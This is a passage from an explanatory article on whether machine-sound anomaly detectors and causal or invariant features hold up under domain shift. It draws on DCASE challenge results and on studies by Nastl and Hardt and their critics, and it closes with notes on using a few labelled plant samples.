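AUROC was lower in the new condition for six of the seven machines and below chance for four. For the recorded toy car, a normal clip from the new condition scored higher than a faulty clip about 62% of the time. No single threshold could work for both conditions on that machine.

Entrants have improved on this, but not by much. The official score combines the AUROC in each condition with a partial AUROC that covers only low false alarm rates. In 2026, 51 teams submitted 168 systems, according to the winning laboratory, MERL (2026). The winner scored 70.2 and the autoencoder 59.8 (DCASE, 2026). The autoencoder ranked 68th, ahead of more than half of the entries. MERL's system used a second microphone further from the machine to learn features that resist background noise, then adjusted the anomaly scores.

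Alarm limits were a bigger problem than the official scores suggest. Four teams' best systems, one of them ranked 29th, flagged every clip from all five machines. On the blower and dust collector, the winning system had an AUROC of 88.6 and found every fault, but a precision of 60.6% implies that it also flagged about 65% of the normal clips. (The official score ignores the limit, so entrants had little reason to set it carefully.)

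In the previous year's contest, 25 of 35 teams beat the organizers' systems in the new condition, six did so in the old one, and four did so in both, according to *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025). Among the top 20, teams with a higher AUROC in one condition tended to have a lower one in the other. Invariance is supposed to avoid this trade-off, although the negative correlation could also come from how the teams adjusted their scores.

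The teams ranked first, fourth and fifth in 2025 did nearly the opposite of making features invariant. They adapted large pretrained networks by training them to classify each clip by its operating attributes or its condition, which makes information about the condition easier to extract. The second-placed team used pretrained networks without further training. A detector can therefore be competitive without invariant features, but the contest does not isolate the effect of any one technique, so it does not prove that classifying conditions works better than ignoring them.

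Even in this contest, the systems have ten normal clips from the new condition before the test begins, which a plant starting an unplanned regime does not have.

### Do causal features transfer better?

Invariance methods are based on the idea that direct causes are the most reliable features, because a mechanism stays the same while other relations change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks with data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains, such as different groups of patients.

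For each task, they used published research to select a set of features that almost certainly cause the outcome and a wider set that arguably do. In the diabetes prediction task, the first set included education and past smoking. High blood pressure went into a separate set because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained many kinds of model on each set and tested them in a domain outside the training data.

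Models trained on all the features were more accurate than models trained on only the causal ones on all 16 tasks, both inside and outside the training domains. They also lost no more accuracy between domains than the causal models did. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure, improved accuracy in new domains. Only eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM and similar methods, which did no better there than standard models trained on the causal features.

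Plant data differ from survey and hospital records, which leave out many causes and in which the selected features may only roughly approximate the true causes. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. In their simulations, models using causal features were the most accurate only after a strong shift.

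*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while many they had classified as non-causal were stable. The classification may have been wrong, or unrecorded common causes may have disturbed the relation. In either case, Nastl and Hardt's test did not compare stable causes with unstable associations.

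In one simulation, the outcome was related to one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features performed better when the non-causal relations stayed the same in the test data, but the model with only the causal feature performed better when those relations reversed.

Another reply attributes the result to hidden common causes whose distribution changes between domains. *When Shifts Happen*, by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, compared standard models with invariance methods on the same kinds of feature set. The table gives their percentage accuracy in new domains.

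| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx, which penalizes unequal errors across domains | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Both invariance methods were less accurate than both standard models on every feature set. Abbavaram and colleagues conclude that a predictor should adapt to the hidden cause instead of ignoring whatever varies with it. They argue that non-causal features help by carrying information about that cause. In a plant, a reading that reflects an unmeasured impurity could therefore be useful even if it affects nothing downstream.

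A few samples from the new regime can help decide which features to trust. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this for linear predictors in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They train one predictor on plentiful old data for each of several feature sets that might be invariant, then use a few labelled samples from the new domain to choose between the predictors.

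Their answer depends on how much better the best predictor is than the others in the new domain. If the gap in average squared error is at least about log(number of candidate sets)/n, the method can use the invariance, as long as there is enough old data and the new inputs are not too different from the old ones. If the gap is smaller, they prove that no algorithm can do so reliably. Large shifts tend to create large gaps, so knowing the causal structure is most useful when the new domain differs a lot from the old.

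Labels can be easy to get in a plant. For a check that predicts flow from other readings, the label is the measured flow, which the plant already records. But, as with any update, someone has to confirm that the pump was healthy when it produced those samples.
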